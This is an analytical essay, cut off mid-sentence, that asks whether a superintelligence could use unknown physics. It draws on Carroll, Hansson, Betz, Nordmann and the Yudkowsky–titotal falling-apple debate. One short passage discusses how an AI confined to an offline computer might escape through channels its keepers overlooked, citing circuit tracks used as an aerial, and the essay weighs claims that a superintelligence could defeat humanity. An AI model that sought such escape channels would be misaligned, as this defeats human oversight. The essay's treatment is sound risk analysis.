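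These limits depend on the particles drifting through the Earth in roughly the numbers astronomers expect, and much lighter ones could go undetected. Candidates also appear occasionally. *Transition magnetic-dipole dark matter and the LZ230616 high-recoil candidate* (2026), for example, concerns a possible event in LZ. If others confirmed such a candidate, it would be a major discovery in physics, but a particle that so rarely leaves a trace in tonnes of xenon would be no easier to use than a neutrino.

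### What the argument assumes and leaves out

Carroll assumes that quantum field theory holds under everyday conditions, and he acknowledges that this assumption could be wrong. The formula (E/M)² is derived within that framework, so it can't be used to estimate how likely the framework is to fail. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions whether facts about large things must always depend on facts about small ones. She argues that the equations physicists use to convert a description at one distance scale into a description at another work equally well in both directions, except at special points, and so give no reason to treat the small scale as more basic. She offers this as a technical possibility that may ease some problems in the theory. If large collections of atoms obeyed extra laws that never appear when a few particles collide, those laws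 would matter for technology.

A more practical objection is that nobody can calculate from the Core Theory how water freezes, let alone how a brain works, so nobody has checked the theory directly against most everyday phenomena. Existing data on turbulence, for example, could contain a discrepancy that nobody has recognised. In 1859 astronomers noticed that Mercury's orbit was turning slightly faster than Newton's theory predicted, and they spent half a century looking for an unseen planet before Einstein explained the discrepancy with a new theory of gravity.

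Physicists have calculated few of the known equations' consequences for large numbers of atoms, but a new effect there would have to act on 10²³ atoms together without disturbing one or two of them. Theory and experiment agree on the magnetism of a single electron to about one part in a trillion. Carroll also argues in an earlier post for Discover, *The effective field theory of everyday life revisited*, that failing to understand superconductivity does not put everything else we know in doubt. The difficulty of a calculation makes its answer uncertain, but it is only very weak evidence that the equations are wrong.

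A superintelligence could go beyond everyday conditions, as people already do at the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), LEP's successor, where protons collide at 1.36 × 10¹³ eV. But it is hard to get anything useful out of such a collision, because its energy is only about two millionths of a joule and the heavy particles it makes usually decay at once.

A heavy, stable, electrically charged particle might be an exception to Carroll's conclusion, because it might make fusion power practical. When a muon, a heavier relative of the electron, replaces an electron in a hydrogen molecule, it pulls the two nuclei about 200 times closer together, near enough to fuse, and then usually goes free to do it again. Experimenters have obtained about 150 fusions from one muon before it decayed or stuck to a helium nucleus. Those fusions release about 2.6 × 10⁹ eV, but making the muon takes around twice as much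 energy. Physicists have looked for stable particles of this kind in collider data and for abnormally heavy atoms in seawater, and have found none. They can't exclude one that is too heavy for any existing collider to produce. So part of Carroll's conclusion depends on the limits of existing accelerators, and an advanced AI might build better ones.

Quantum gravity is much further out of reach. Its effects should become strong at about 10²⁸ eV, and a ring built with the LHC's magnets would need a circumference of about 2,000 light years to reach that energy. Gravity could become strong at far lower energies if space has extra dimensions that are small but not too small, because gravity would spread into them at short distances. For two extra dimensions, Murata and colleagues report that LHC results put this lower energy above 1.12 × 10¹³ eV and the size of the dimensions below about 4 micrometres.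 Ten years earlier, the best limits were 4.6 × 10¹² eV and 23 micrometres. A civilisation that could take stars apart could build far larger colliders than ours, so the new-physics claim would be more plausible if the limits claim had already come true.

None of this limits the consequences of known laws that nobody has worked out yet. A physicist in 1985 who accepted all of Carroll's argument would have had no reason to expect or rule out a ceramic that superconducts at 93 kelvin.

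### Principles and present engineering

People call a technology physically impossible both when it would violate a well-tested principle and when nobody can currently build it. Rutherford's doubts about nuclear energy concerned one kind of apparatus, and the supposed ceiling of about 30 kelvin for superconductors rested on one mechanism. Later work overcame both limits without changing the general principles of physics. The speed-of-light limit and the laws of thermodynamics are harder to get around because they apply to every mechanism.

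A heat engine that takes in heat at an absolute temperature T₁ and releases it at T₂ can turn at most a fraction 1 − T₂/T₁ of the heat into work. At 1,800 and 300 kelvin, the limit is 83 per cent. The best gas-fired power stations reach about 64 per cent. A superintelligence might design engines that close much of this gap, but none could exceed 83 per cent at those temperatures. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, predicts that any machine's heat engines will obey this limit, and describes a better understanding of physics as very unlikely to overturn the laws already known.

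In computing, the corresponding principle is *Landauer's bound*. Erasing a bit puts a memory into the same state whether it held a 0 or a 1. Reducing two possible states to one lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must take up at least kT ln 2 of heat at temperature T. At room temperature that is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In 2012 Antoine Bérut and colleagues stored a bit in the position of a tiny bead, measured the heat released by erasing it, and found that the heat approached this value as they erased the bit more slowly.

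Today's chips use far more energy than Landauer's bound, the minimum needed to erase one bit of information. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, uses about 700 watts to perform around 10¹⁵ low-precision operations a second. That is 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, roughly 240 million times the bound. An operation on an ordinary chip erases many bits, perhaps a thousand or more, so the true gap is probably nearer a factor of 100,000. Engineers could in principle gain more than that, because the bound applies only to erasing information, and a computer that keeps every step reversible need not erase much. So although Landauer's bound is about as secure as anything in physics, it sets no firm limit on how much computation a machine could do.

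The speed of light would limit a large machine more directly. A signal needs at least 42 thousandths of a second to cross a distance equal to the Earth's diameter, and in that time a 3 GHz processor completes more than 100 million steps. A mind spread across the planet would have to do most of its thinking locally. Faster-than-light signalling would take more than the discovery of a new particle, because according to relativity two faster-than-light transmitters in relative motion could send a message into their own past. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos had travelled from Geneva to Italy about 60 billionths of a second faster than light would have. Most other physicists suspected a mistake, and the team later found a badly connected cable.

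Well-tested principles have sometimes failed. Until 1956, nearly all physicists believed that the laws of nature don't distinguish between left and right. Then Tsung-Dao Lee and Chen-Ning Yang pointed out that nobody had tested this for the weak force, and within months Chien-Shiung Wu and her colleagues found that the weak force does distinguish them. Energy conservation was also doubted around 1930, when electrons from radioactive decay seemed to have too little energy. Niels Bohr was ready to give up the principle, but Wolfgang Pauli suggested that an unseen particle was carrying away the rest, and the particle turned out to be the neutrino. Left–right symmetry failed where no one had tested it, as Carroll would expect. But people have looked nearly everywhere for exceptions to energy conservation and the second law, often because they hoped to profit from finding one.

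AI Impacts defines a superintelligence as bound by the laws of physics even if it has unlimited computing power. The definition is sensible, but it doesn't specify which laws are the true ones. Anyone who thinks an AI might send signals faster than light must assume that relativity fails somewhere and that a machine could reach the conditions where it does. Closing the 36-percentage-point efficiency gap between a real power station and a perfect one would not require known physics to fail, and neither would most of the advances predicted by the limits claim.

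 (At the temperatures given above, 19 of those points are available. The rest would take hotter engines, or generators such as fuel cells that do not run on heat.)

### Whether more thought can replace experiment

Even if usable effects exist, an AI would still have to find them. People have long disputed how much laboratory work that would take, using the example of a falling apple.

In the 2008 story *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky imagines a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to change brightness, one every second, each conveying one bit. After a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which they eventually interpret as a picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. A second and third picture follow at ten-year intervals. The third forces a major revision of their theory of the physics in the pictures, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Yudkowsky uses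 the story to argue that even Einstein used his evidence very inefficiently. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam would invent general relativity "as a hypothesis" by the third frame of a video of a falling apple, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis.

He accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can infer from data. On average, one more bit can eliminate at most half of the remaining probability, so a theory that starts with a credence of 2⁻ᵏ needs about k bits to become probable. A common proposal is to set a theory's starting credence at about 2⁻ᵏ, where k is the length in bits of the shortest computer program that expresses it. If general relativity takes 8,000 bits, which is only a guess, the limit seems to leave a great deal of room, because a single photograph can contain millions of bits.

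But hardly any of those bits help to choose between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Over a fall of one metre, general relativity changes Newton's prediction by less than a nanometre, while one pixel of the webcam's picture might cover a millimetre, so the likelihood ratio is almost exactly 1. If Newton's theory is 100 bits shorter, it starts with odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 over Einstein's, and recording more falling apples would leave those odds almost unchanged.

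The computational physicist titotal, in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* (2023), argues that a superintelligence watching the video would not even get as far as Newton. He grants that two frames might be enough to work out that objects exist in three dimensions, and three to see that motion can speed up. After that, each new frame adds less. Newton held that all masses attract each other, but a video of two falling apples shows them moving downwards side by side. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, the force between them is about 3 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which would move each apple about a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's own figure for the acceleration is ten times too low, which does not affect his point.) A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects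 in a laboratory in the 1790s, but he needed a 160 kg ball, a delicate balance and a cage to keep out the wind.

Many other theories fit the same frames. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, objects might have some unseen property like electric charge, or the camera might be in an accelerating spaceship. The spaceship example slightly weakens titotal's argument, because Einstein began working towards general relativity when he noticed that a person in an accelerating box could not tell the acceleration from gravity. But to prefer Newton's explanation, the machine would have to suppose an object outside the frame about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in view. titotal also says that his own pictures of an apple and some grass came from computer graphics programs that contained neither Newton's law of gravity nor Einstein's, so a machine that confidently deduced either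 from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them.

Some of Yudkowsky's defenders reply that a photograph shows much more than a falling object. A powerful enough mind might work out how light behaves from shadows and reflections, and from there arrive at relativity. titotal doubts this, since a webcam reduces light to three colour channels and the machine would lack temperature data for anything it saw. The two writers are also partly defending different claims, and both could be right. Yudkowsky says that general relativity would be on the list of hypotheses, while titotal denies that it would be near the top. The length of the list matters for technology because a machine could test ten candidates but not 10³⁰.

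titotal agrees that an AI given the same information could do physics "way, way faster" than people did, and that a real one would have far more to go on than a webcam. It could read everything scientists have published. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that Fermi's uranium nuclei might be breaking into large pieces, and hardly anyone followed it up for four years. A better reader of the evidence might have saved those years. It would still have had to measure how many neutrons each fission released.

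Software can already find laws in suitable data. According to *Superintelligence and physical law*, a post on LessWrong, a program in 2009 took a few hours to find the formula for the energy of a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from another) from recordings of its motion. The recordings covered a wide range of speeds and angles, which exposed wrong formulas. In *The Einstein Test*, Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld (2025) propose a harder trial, in which a machine must produce an insight as disruptive as relativity. A fair version would have to give the machine only what people knew beforehand, and it is difficult to keep a century of later physics out of a modern AI's training text.

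The Effective Altruism Forum essay describes what seems the most likely approach for an AI asked to invent a fusion power plant. The AI would start from known ways of confining the hot gas, run imperfect simulations, and choose the experiments that would teach it the most. Better thinking would reduce the number of experiments but not eliminate them. The reduction could be very large where the equations are known but their consequences haven't been worked out, and an experiment mainly checks an approximation.

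A superintelligence's advantage would probably be smaller in unknown fundamental physics. Precise measurements at low energy can reveal a heavy particle indirectly, and physicists estimated the top quark's mass this way before they found it in 1995. A superintelligence might estimate the masses of particles beyond the reach of any present collider in the same way, but it would still need a machine that could make them.

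## Declining to rule something out and thinking it likely

Carroll's argument makes it improbable that a superintelligence would find useful new particles or forces, but it doesn't prove that there are none. Defenders of the new-physics claim are therefore right that we cannot rule it out. But much less follows from this than people tend to think, partly because "possible" has several meanings.

### Kinds of possibility

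A claim is *logically possible* if it contains no contradiction. Travelling faster than light is logically possible, but drawing a square circle is not. A claim is *physically possible* if it is consistent with the true laws of nature, whatever they turn out to be. A claim is *epistemically possible* for someone if what she knows does not rule it out, however improbable it is.

Something can be epistemically possible without being possible in any other sense. Nobody knows whether the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π is a 7, so both answers are epistemically possible, even though one of them contradicts the definition of π.

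The philosopher Gregor Betz (2016) points out in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* that we have no way of finding out what is really possible apart from what we know. If we call faster-than-light travel really impossible, we are claiming that our knowledge excludes it and that this knowledge is correct. Calling it really possible means claiming that our knowledge doesn't exclude it and that we are missing nothing relevant, but where the physics is unknown, we know that we are missing something.

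In *If and Then*, a critique of speculation about nanotechnology, Nordmann (2007) also distinguishes what the laws of nature permit from what people can build. He thinks many promises about nanotechnology depend on confusing the two.

### What the phrase leaves open

Someone who says "we cannot rule it out" is saying only that they give the outcome a probability above 0. They could truthfully say it of winning a lottery with one chance in a million, or of rain tomorrow when they think rain is 90% likely. Usually they can't rule out the opposite either, so the phrase favours neither side.

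"Remote possibility" is also vague. In 1939 Szilard and the physicist Isidor Rabi wanted their colleagues to keep research on nuclear chain reactions secret. By Szilard's account, Fermi objected that a chain reaction was only a remote possibility. Rabi asked what he meant, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if it means they might die of it. Once Fermi had given a number, it was clear that they disagreed about how to treat a ten per cent risk.

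The statistician Dennis Lindley gave the name *Cromwell's rule* to the principle that no empirical claim should have a credence of exactly 0 or 1. The name refers to Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to think it possible that it was mistaken. Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence of 0, because odds of 0 multiplied by any likelihood ratio are still 0. Lindley's example was someone so certain the moon is not made of green cheese that he would not change his mind even if astronauts returned with samples of the cheese.

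Any credence above 0, however small, satisfies Cromwell's rule. Suppose each new finding is four times as likely if a prediction is true as if it is false, even given the earlier findings. Someone who starts with a credence of one in a million and someone who starts at 10⁻³⁰ could both eventually change their minds, but the first needs ten findings to reach even odds and the second needs fifty.

We also can't fix the rule by setting a minimum credence for everything we can't rule out. The number of grains of sand on Earth ends in one of ten million seven-digit combinations, and we can't rule out any of them. If we gave each a credence of at least one in a million, the credences would add up to at least 10, but credences in mutually exclusive claims can't add up to more than 1.

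In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, Yudkowsky describes how people misuse the gap between a tiny probability and zero. He had told an acquaintance who did not believe in evolution that humans and chimpanzees share 98 per cent of their DNA. The acquaintance suggested this might be a coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at about 2 to the power of 750 million to one, a number with some 226 million digits, and the acquaintance answered that there was still a chance. He treated any argument that left some chance as one he could ignore. Yudkowsky replies that a person who may ignore a probability of one in a googol (10¹⁰⁰) might as well ignore a probability of zero, and that someone who may not ignore the first can't ignore 0.9 either.

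Yudkowsky admits that he no longer knows where he got his figure, and that people who calculate odds like these are wrong far more often than the odds imply. A reader of the post thought the acquaintance might have been right to distrust the number. That distrust gives little support to the coincidence theory, which would still be far too unlikely to believe if the odds against it were only a billion to one.

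### Choosing which possibility to discuss

In *Privileging the Hypothesis*, Yudkowsky imagines a murder in a city of a million people, with no fingerprints and no witnesses. A detective suggests considering whether Mortimer Q. Snodgrass did it, since it could have been him. But it could equally have been anyone else in the city. If a witness later reports that the killer had brown hair, as Mortimer does, the police may feel that they are making progress, although they have never looked at the other brown-haired people.

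Yudkowsky argues that most of the evidence needed to find the truth goes toward identifying the few candidates that deserve attention. If one of a billion boxes contains a diamond, narrowing them down to ten or fewer takes about 27 bits of evidence, and only about four more bits give a better than even chance of picking the right one. Narrowing a city of a million people down to ten suspects takes about 17 bits, and a detective who names a suspect without evidence singling that person out has skipped that step.

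He also describes how people let doubt about one subject spread to another. A creationist notices that biologists disagree about some detail of evolution and concludes that creation may be right, when the biologists only doubted which evolutionary explanation was correct. The new-physics claim can lead to the same mistake. Physicists do not know what dark matter is, but the explanations they are considering are particles that hardly interact with anything, or changes to the theory of gravity at the scale of galaxies. Their uncertainty is no reason to expect a new force that could be used in a laboratory, let alone faster-than-light travel, which probably comes up so often because novelists need it for their plots.

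Alternatives are sometimes harder to count than they are in a murder inquiry. Yudkowsky accuses physicists of privileging a hypothesis when they suppose that quantum mechanics describes a single world instead of many. One reader objected that there are only these two hypotheses, but another listed at least three more. A reader also pointed out that a tradition thousands of years old about where Troy stood is itself some evidence. Popularity can count as evidence if it has a plausible connection with the truth, but the popularity of warp drives has no such connection.

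### How people use "can" and how they hear it

The wording of predictions makes this worse. In four experiments in Teigen and Filkuková's *Can &gt; Will* (2013), participants saw how a product feature varied and wrote natural sentences about it using "will" or "can". When laptop batteries lasted between 1.5 and 3.5 hours, people wrote that a battery *will* last 1.5 or 2.5 hours, but that it *can* last 3.5. They often added "at least" or "about" to "will", and "up to" to "can". The pattern was the same for good and bad outcomes. In *Verbal Probabilities*, Teigen, Juanchich and Filkuková found that speakers similarly used "possible" for high or maximal values that were unlikely.

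In a fifth experiment, Teigen and Filkuková found that readers took "can" in such sentences to imply that the outcome was probable, even though speakers use the word to describe extreme cases, which are usually rare. In five other experiments about cosmetics and drugs, reported in *Interpretations of "can" and "will" in Consumer Communication About Risks and Benefits*, Filkuková and Teigen found that people thought side effects that "can" happen were more frequent than the intended benefits.

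These statements were about products, whose performance varies measurably. No published experiment has tested whether people read sentences about superintelligence the same way, but it would be surprising if they read them more carefully. A writer who says that a superintelligence could do things we believe to be impossible may be describing the most extreme outcome she can imagine. Official scales of probability words exist partly to prevent this kind of misunderstanding.

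### Hansson's tests

In *Great Uncertainty About Small Things* (2005), Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher who works on risk, defines a *mere possibility argument* as one that draws a practical conclusion only from the fact that an action may have certain consequences. He met many such arguments in the debate about nanotechnology. In the negative version, A can lead to B, B would be bad, and so we should not do A. In the positive version, B would be good, and so we should do A.

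Hansson does not think that such arguments are always bad. A visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. There is no particular reason to believe that it is, but he ought to listen, partly because he loses nothing by putting it down.

Anyone can invent as many of these arguments as they like. Almost any action, for example, could start a quarrel that ends in a war. People therefore tend to consider only the possibilities somebody has happened to mention, or to pick the ones that suit their side. Hansson proposes two tests to prevent this.

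The *test of alternative effects* is to look for an opposite effect of the same action that is at least as plausible and important. Nanotechnology might lead to brain implants that control people's behaviour, but also to implants that let disabled people move again. The *test of alternative causes* is to ask whether something just as bad is equally plausible without the action. Critics feared that nanotechnology would widen the gap between those who have it and those who don't, but any useful technology might do that, including whatever people would develop instead.

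"No less plausible" sounds like a comparison of probabilities, which Hansson was trying to avoid. His answer, which seems fair, is that the condition also holds when nobody can tell which effect is more plausible. If somebody can tell, we have better information than a mere possibility and should use it.

Hansson later made the tests part of a procedure with five steps:

1. Search for mere possibility arguments that point in different directions.
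2. Use science to make them more specific or to refute them.
3. Apply the two tests to those that are left.
4. Judge how serious the remaining ones are by their novelty, by whether the effects have limits in space and time, and by whether they disturb complex systems that are in balance.
5. Imagine looking back on the decision from each possible future, and choose one that we could defend from all of them.

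Hansson (2007) explains in *Hypothetical Retrospection* that the last step is to judge the decision by our present values and by what we could have known when we made it. A bad outcome therefore does not automatically make it a bad decision.

### Unknown physics under the tests

Suppose someone argues that nobody should build a superintelligence because it could use unknown physics to destroy us. It is easy to find an opposing argument, that we must build one because it might use unknown physics to stop a catastrophe that we couldn't stop or even notice.

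Scientists can sometimes rule out a frightening possibility. In 1969 there was a brief scare about "polywater", a supposed form of water that would convert all the ordinary water on Earth into itself. As Hansson recounts in *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), its alleged properties made little chemical sense, and chemists soon showed that it did not exist. Fears that the Large Hadron Collider would destroy the planet were answered differently, by pointing out that particles from space have always struck the Earth with as much energy or more. The most energetic one on record, from 1991, would have produced a collision with more than 50 times the LHC's energy if it was a proton.

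That is good evidence against accidents with colliders. It is weaker evidence against a machine that arranges matter on purpose because, as in Nielsen's example of water, very few of the possible arrangements have occurred by chance. But Carroll's argument and the measured limits on new forces also apply to deliberate use, and they leave only a little room for unknown physics.

The test of alternative effects is a stronger objection. Nobody has a reason to think that unknown physics would be better suited to destroying people than to protecting them. Hansson argues in the same way against the theory that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. Studies have found autism to be no more common among vaccinated children, and nobody has a plausible mechanism. It remains a mere possibility that the vaccine causes autism, just as it is a mere possibility that the vaccine prevents it.

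As Hansson notes, if the two effects are equally important, they only cancel, so a mirror claim does not show that we should do the opposite. One could restore the argument about unknown physics by saying that destruction is generally easier than protection, or that a machine with hostile goals would choose the destructive uses. Either may be true, but the argument then depends on a claim about weapons or the machine's goals, and it would work just as well with an engineered virus as with a new force.

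The claim does better on the test of alternative causes. If usable unknown physics exists, a superintelligence would probably find it sooner than human physicists would, so the danger is less plausible without a superintelligence. This ties the claim to AI to some extent, but does not make it more likely that such physics exists.

A disaster caused by unknown physics would also score highly on Hansson's signs of seriousness, because it would be new and might have no limits in space or time. This seems to be a weakness in the criteria, since anyone who invents a disaster can make it as new and as large as they like.

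The final step is to imagine looking back after the disaster. If unknown forces caused it, a developer who had prepared only for cyberattacks and engineered viruses could reasonably say that she had no evidence to guide her. She could hardly say that if she had failed to prepare for engineered viruses and they caused the disaster.

Unmodelled effects do much better on the same tests. If people try to confine an AI in a computer with no network connection, it might send or receive signals through something they have overlooked. Layzell's circuits used the tracks on a circuit board as an aerial, so this claim has both a mechanism and a precedent. The mirror claim is also weaker, because only the program searching for a way out can benefit from a channel that its keepers have overlooked.

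### Working with possibilities alone

Betz agrees that people often have to decide without probabilities, but wants them to sort possibilities more carefully. He calls a possibility *verified* if someone has shown that it is consistent with what we know, and *falsified* if someone has shown that it isn't. Many are neither. A new force weaker than the measured limits is verified in the sense that nothing we know excludes it. A force that could throw a stone across a room, at a range long enough for us to have noticed, is falsified. "Some effect we haven't thought of" is too vague to test, so the fact that nobody has falsified it doesn't count in its favor. Betz still thinks people should plan for surprises, because their list of possibilities may be badly wrong.

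The sorting matters because some rules for deciding without probabilities use only the best or worst outcomes. *Maximin*, for example, is the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst outcome of building a superintelligence is −1,000 on some scale of value, and the worst outcome of not building it is 0, then under maximin we should not build it. Suppose someone then adds that unknown physics might destroy the Earth, that only a superintelligence could prevent this, and that this outcome is also worth −1,000. The worst outcomes are now equal, so maximin no longer favours either option. One unverified possibility has changed the advice, and anyone can supply another. Betz credits Hansson with observing that drawing the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as the choice of rule.

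### From "if" to "then"

Nordmann thinks that much speculative writing doesn't even make an argument from possibility. A writer starts a sentence with "if" and a technology that might one day exist, and ends it with a consequence that demands attention now, as though the technology were on its way. Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional". In his most extreme example, the idea that if we could provide immortality, withholding it would be like murder turns into the idea that anyone who doubts the research is complicit in murder.

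In one of his cases, researchers had helped paralysed patients to spell out words through a link between brain and computer. The rate rose from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later. According to the draft minutes of a workshop, it might match natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. A twentyfold gain every four years would have reached that level by about 2013. In 2023 two teams reported implants that decoded attempted speech at 62 and 78 words a minute, roughly half the normal speed. The possibility was real enough, but both dates were too early.

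It is also easy to go from not ruling out unknown physics to treating it as likely. Someone might write that if a superintelligence could use unknown physics, no computer would hold it, and then dismiss every proposal for confining one. That dismissal is justified only if a superintelligence probably could use unknown physics.

Nordmann objects to this partly because he thinks ethical concern is a scarce resource that people waste on incredible futures while neglecting technologies that already exist. He contrasts this practice with the response to global warming, where people were convinced the trend was real before they discussed what to do about it.

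He also criticises the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote in 2006 that assuming human-level AI to be impossible, or thousands of years away, was at least as unwarranted as assuming the opposite. Bostrom inferred that it was important to consider such machines arriving within 50 years. Nordmann reads this as a step from uncertainty to equal probability, which is a little harsh, since Bostrom concluded only that people should consider the possibility. Twenty years later, it was clearly worth considering, but the inference is still unsound, because it would work equally well for machines that arrive within five years or that run on unknown physics.

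The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied that the worry about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, she argued, scientists would have to work without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would be impossible. She thought people should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, even if it is not the most current or most likely. Hansson quotes her argument that some very unlikely events have consequences so bad that preparing for them brings the best net benefits. Her example was the lawsuit to stop the collider, and Hansson answers it by pointing to the particles from space.

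Roache is right that a low probability is not enough to dismiss a subject. But she recommends weighing probabilities against consequences, and Nordmann objects to sentences that drop the probability. A writer could satisfy both by stating how probable the "if" is and continuing to take that number into account. The collider is an awkward example for Roache because the physics made the danger too improbable to be worth much preparation. Armin Grunwald, who later surveyed the debate, also sees a place for speculation about future technologies, provided that people make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on and don't present it as applied ethics.

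### When failing to rule something out is enough

Roache's argument is correct for many ordinary risks. If a harm has probability p and would cost L, and a precaution that costs C removes a fraction r of the risk, then the precaution is worth taking on average when

p × r × L > C

Suppose an AI system might enable an attack that does $100 billion of damage, and safeguards that cost $20 million would prevent it entirely. The safeguards are worth buying if the probability of the attack is above 1 in 5,000. The developer can therefore have reason to buy them without thinking the attack likely. In this setting, "we cannot rule it out" means that the developer cannot show the probability is below that threshold. If the only effective precaution were to abandon a product worth $10 billion, the threshold would be 1 in 10. The same possibility can therefore justify a cheap precaution but not an expensive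 one, and an international treaty to stop AI research would be expensive.

The accuracy of an estimate matters most near the threshold. A note in Hansson's *Evaluating the Uncertainties* (2016) cites an influential American study from 1975 that predicted one core meltdown in every 20,000 years of reactor operation. After about 15,000 reactor-years there had been ten, or one in every 1,500. A developer who calculated a probability of 1 in 20,000 would skip the $20 million safeguards, but that would be a mistake if the calculation were too low by as much as the reactor study's.

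AI developers have adopted a standard of this kind. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards than its earlier models because it could no longer rule out that the model could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, though it had not established that the model could do so. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached the "critical" level of ability in cyberattacks, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it classed the model as critical, and two days later it began to release a version that refuses advanced cyberattack requests.

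These statements carry some information because the companies could have said the opposite. Suppose, using invented numbers, that tests fail to clear 99 per cent of dangerous models and 20 per cent of harmless ones. A failure to clear a model then has a likelihood ratio of about 5, which raises a credence of 0.05 that the model is dangerous to about 0.21. By contrast, nobody has a test that could show that a future superintelligence would be unable to use unknown physics. We would be unable to rule out that danger whether or not it was real, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and our credence should stay the same.

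The standard also needs a way for a model to pass later. In July 1974, for example, biologists voluntarily postponed certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and in February 1975 a conference agreed that the dangers were manageable and work could resume with safeguards. Hansson finds that this is unusual. When there was no good test for HIV, many countries imposed a lifetime ban on blood donation by men who have sex with men, and some kept it long after better tests had made a shorter ban sufficient.

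### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

If L is large enough, almost any precaution is worth taking under the formula. In the seventeenth century, Blaise Pascal argued that a person should try to believe in God because the reward is infinite if God exists, and any credence above 0 multiplied by infinity is infinite. In a modern version, *Pascal's mugging*, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens something terrible if he doesn't get it. He is almost certainly lying, but whatever credence you give his threat, he can increase the threatened harm until the expected loss exceeds five dollars.

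The usual way of setting starting credences by length, introduced with the falling apple, doesn't make threats less believable in proportion to their size. A huge number can have a short description, such as "ten to the power of a googol". If mentioning that many victims adds 300 bits to the shortest program that describes the threat, the credence falls by a factor of about 10⁹⁰, while the number of victims rises by vastly more.

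A small probability alone does not make something a case of this type. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech for a secular solstice gathering, puts the chance of a serious crash on a short car journey at around one in a hundred million. That figure is probably too low, since Americans suffer more than one road death per hundred million miles driven. But wearing a seatbelt would be sensible even at those odds, because it takes almost no effort and we know roughly how often crashes happen.

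Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid paying the mugger. We could limit how good or bad an outcome can be, so that past some point a bigger threat counts for no more. But then someone already close to the limit would hardly care whether a disaster killed another billion people. We could ignore probabilities below some cut-off, but the result would depend on how we divide up the risk. A driver with a cut-off of one in a million would ignore a 1 in 100 million risk of crashing on every journey, although over 50,000 journeys it adds up to 1 in 2,000. Robin Hanson, an economist, suggested that if a claim puts you in a position to decide the fate of N people, your credence in it should fall roughly as 1/N, because few people can ever be in such a position. This blocks the mugger, but for a large enough N, a person who really was in that position would have to disbelieve very good evidence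 of it.

Another reply is that an opposite possibility cancels the threat. Perhaps a different god punishes people who believe for the sake of a reward, or a second mugger will do something worse if you pay the first. This resembles Hansson's test of alternative effects, but it is weak when the stakes are vast, because even the slightest difference between the two credences is enormous once multiplied by an enormous number. People who use expected values this way would have to know that the two possibilities balance exactly.

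Most warnings about AI don't depend on multiplying a tiny probability by enormous stakes, as someone would do by giving the new-physics claim a credence of 10⁻¹² and multiplying that by the population of a future galaxy. Yudkowsky, for example, gave a journalist a 99.5 per cent chance of being killed by AI.

In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky is also suspicious of people who use small numbers to avoid a conclusion. He cites from memory a remark by Fermi, made about two years before Fermi built a reactor, that nuclear energy was fifty years away, if it could be done at all. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had known that small probabilities of large effects can matter, he would have made up an even smaller probability, such as one in ten thousand, to avoid acting on it. Perhaps he would have, but by Szilard's account, when Rabi asked Fermi for a number in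 1939, Fermi said ten per cent, and Rabi found that alarming without any theory of tiny probabilities.

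## Predicting an outcome without knowing how it will come about

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can sometimes foresee where a process will end without foreseeing any of the steps. Their confidence, including Yudkowsky's figure of 99.5 per cent, rests on this argument and not on working out how an AI would kill a journalist. They think nobody can predict the method.

### Easy calls and hard calls

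In *Hard Calls and Easy Calls*, the introduction to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish *easy calls*, which are predictions people can make reliably, from *hard calls*, which nobody can. Lincoln Quirk's review of the book, *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two of their examples. We can be nearly certain that your lottery ticket will lose tomorrow without knowing which numbers will come up, and we know that an ice cube will melt in a glass of hot water even though we can't calculate where each molecule will go. Yudkowsky and Soares consider it "a very easy call" that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but a hard call to predict how.

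We can be confident that a lottery ticket won't win the jackpot because we can count the possible combinations. Britain's main lottery has about 45 million, and only one wins. Physicists can make a similar argument about the ice, since almost all the ways its molecules could move end with a melted cube. Nobody has a comparable count of the ways a conflict with a superintelligence could go. Quirk objects that the comparison with physics suggests the certainty of a natural law, which he guesses is more certainty than even Yudkowsky and Soares feel.

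Easy calls can also fail, as the book acknowledges. In 1972 an airliner broke up about 10,000 metres above Czechoslovakia, and anyone would have predicted that everybody on board would die. Vesna Vulović, a flight attendant, survived. Her survival doesn't make that a bad prediction, but "easy call" could describe a credence of 0.95 or of 0.9999, and the difference matters a great deal when the question is about human extinction.

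### The stronger player

A beginner who plays against Stockfish, a chess program, cannot predict its moves. If she could, she could play those moves herself and would be as good as the program. She can still be nearly certain that she will lose. Chess players put a number on this with Elo ratings. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a draw as half a point, is

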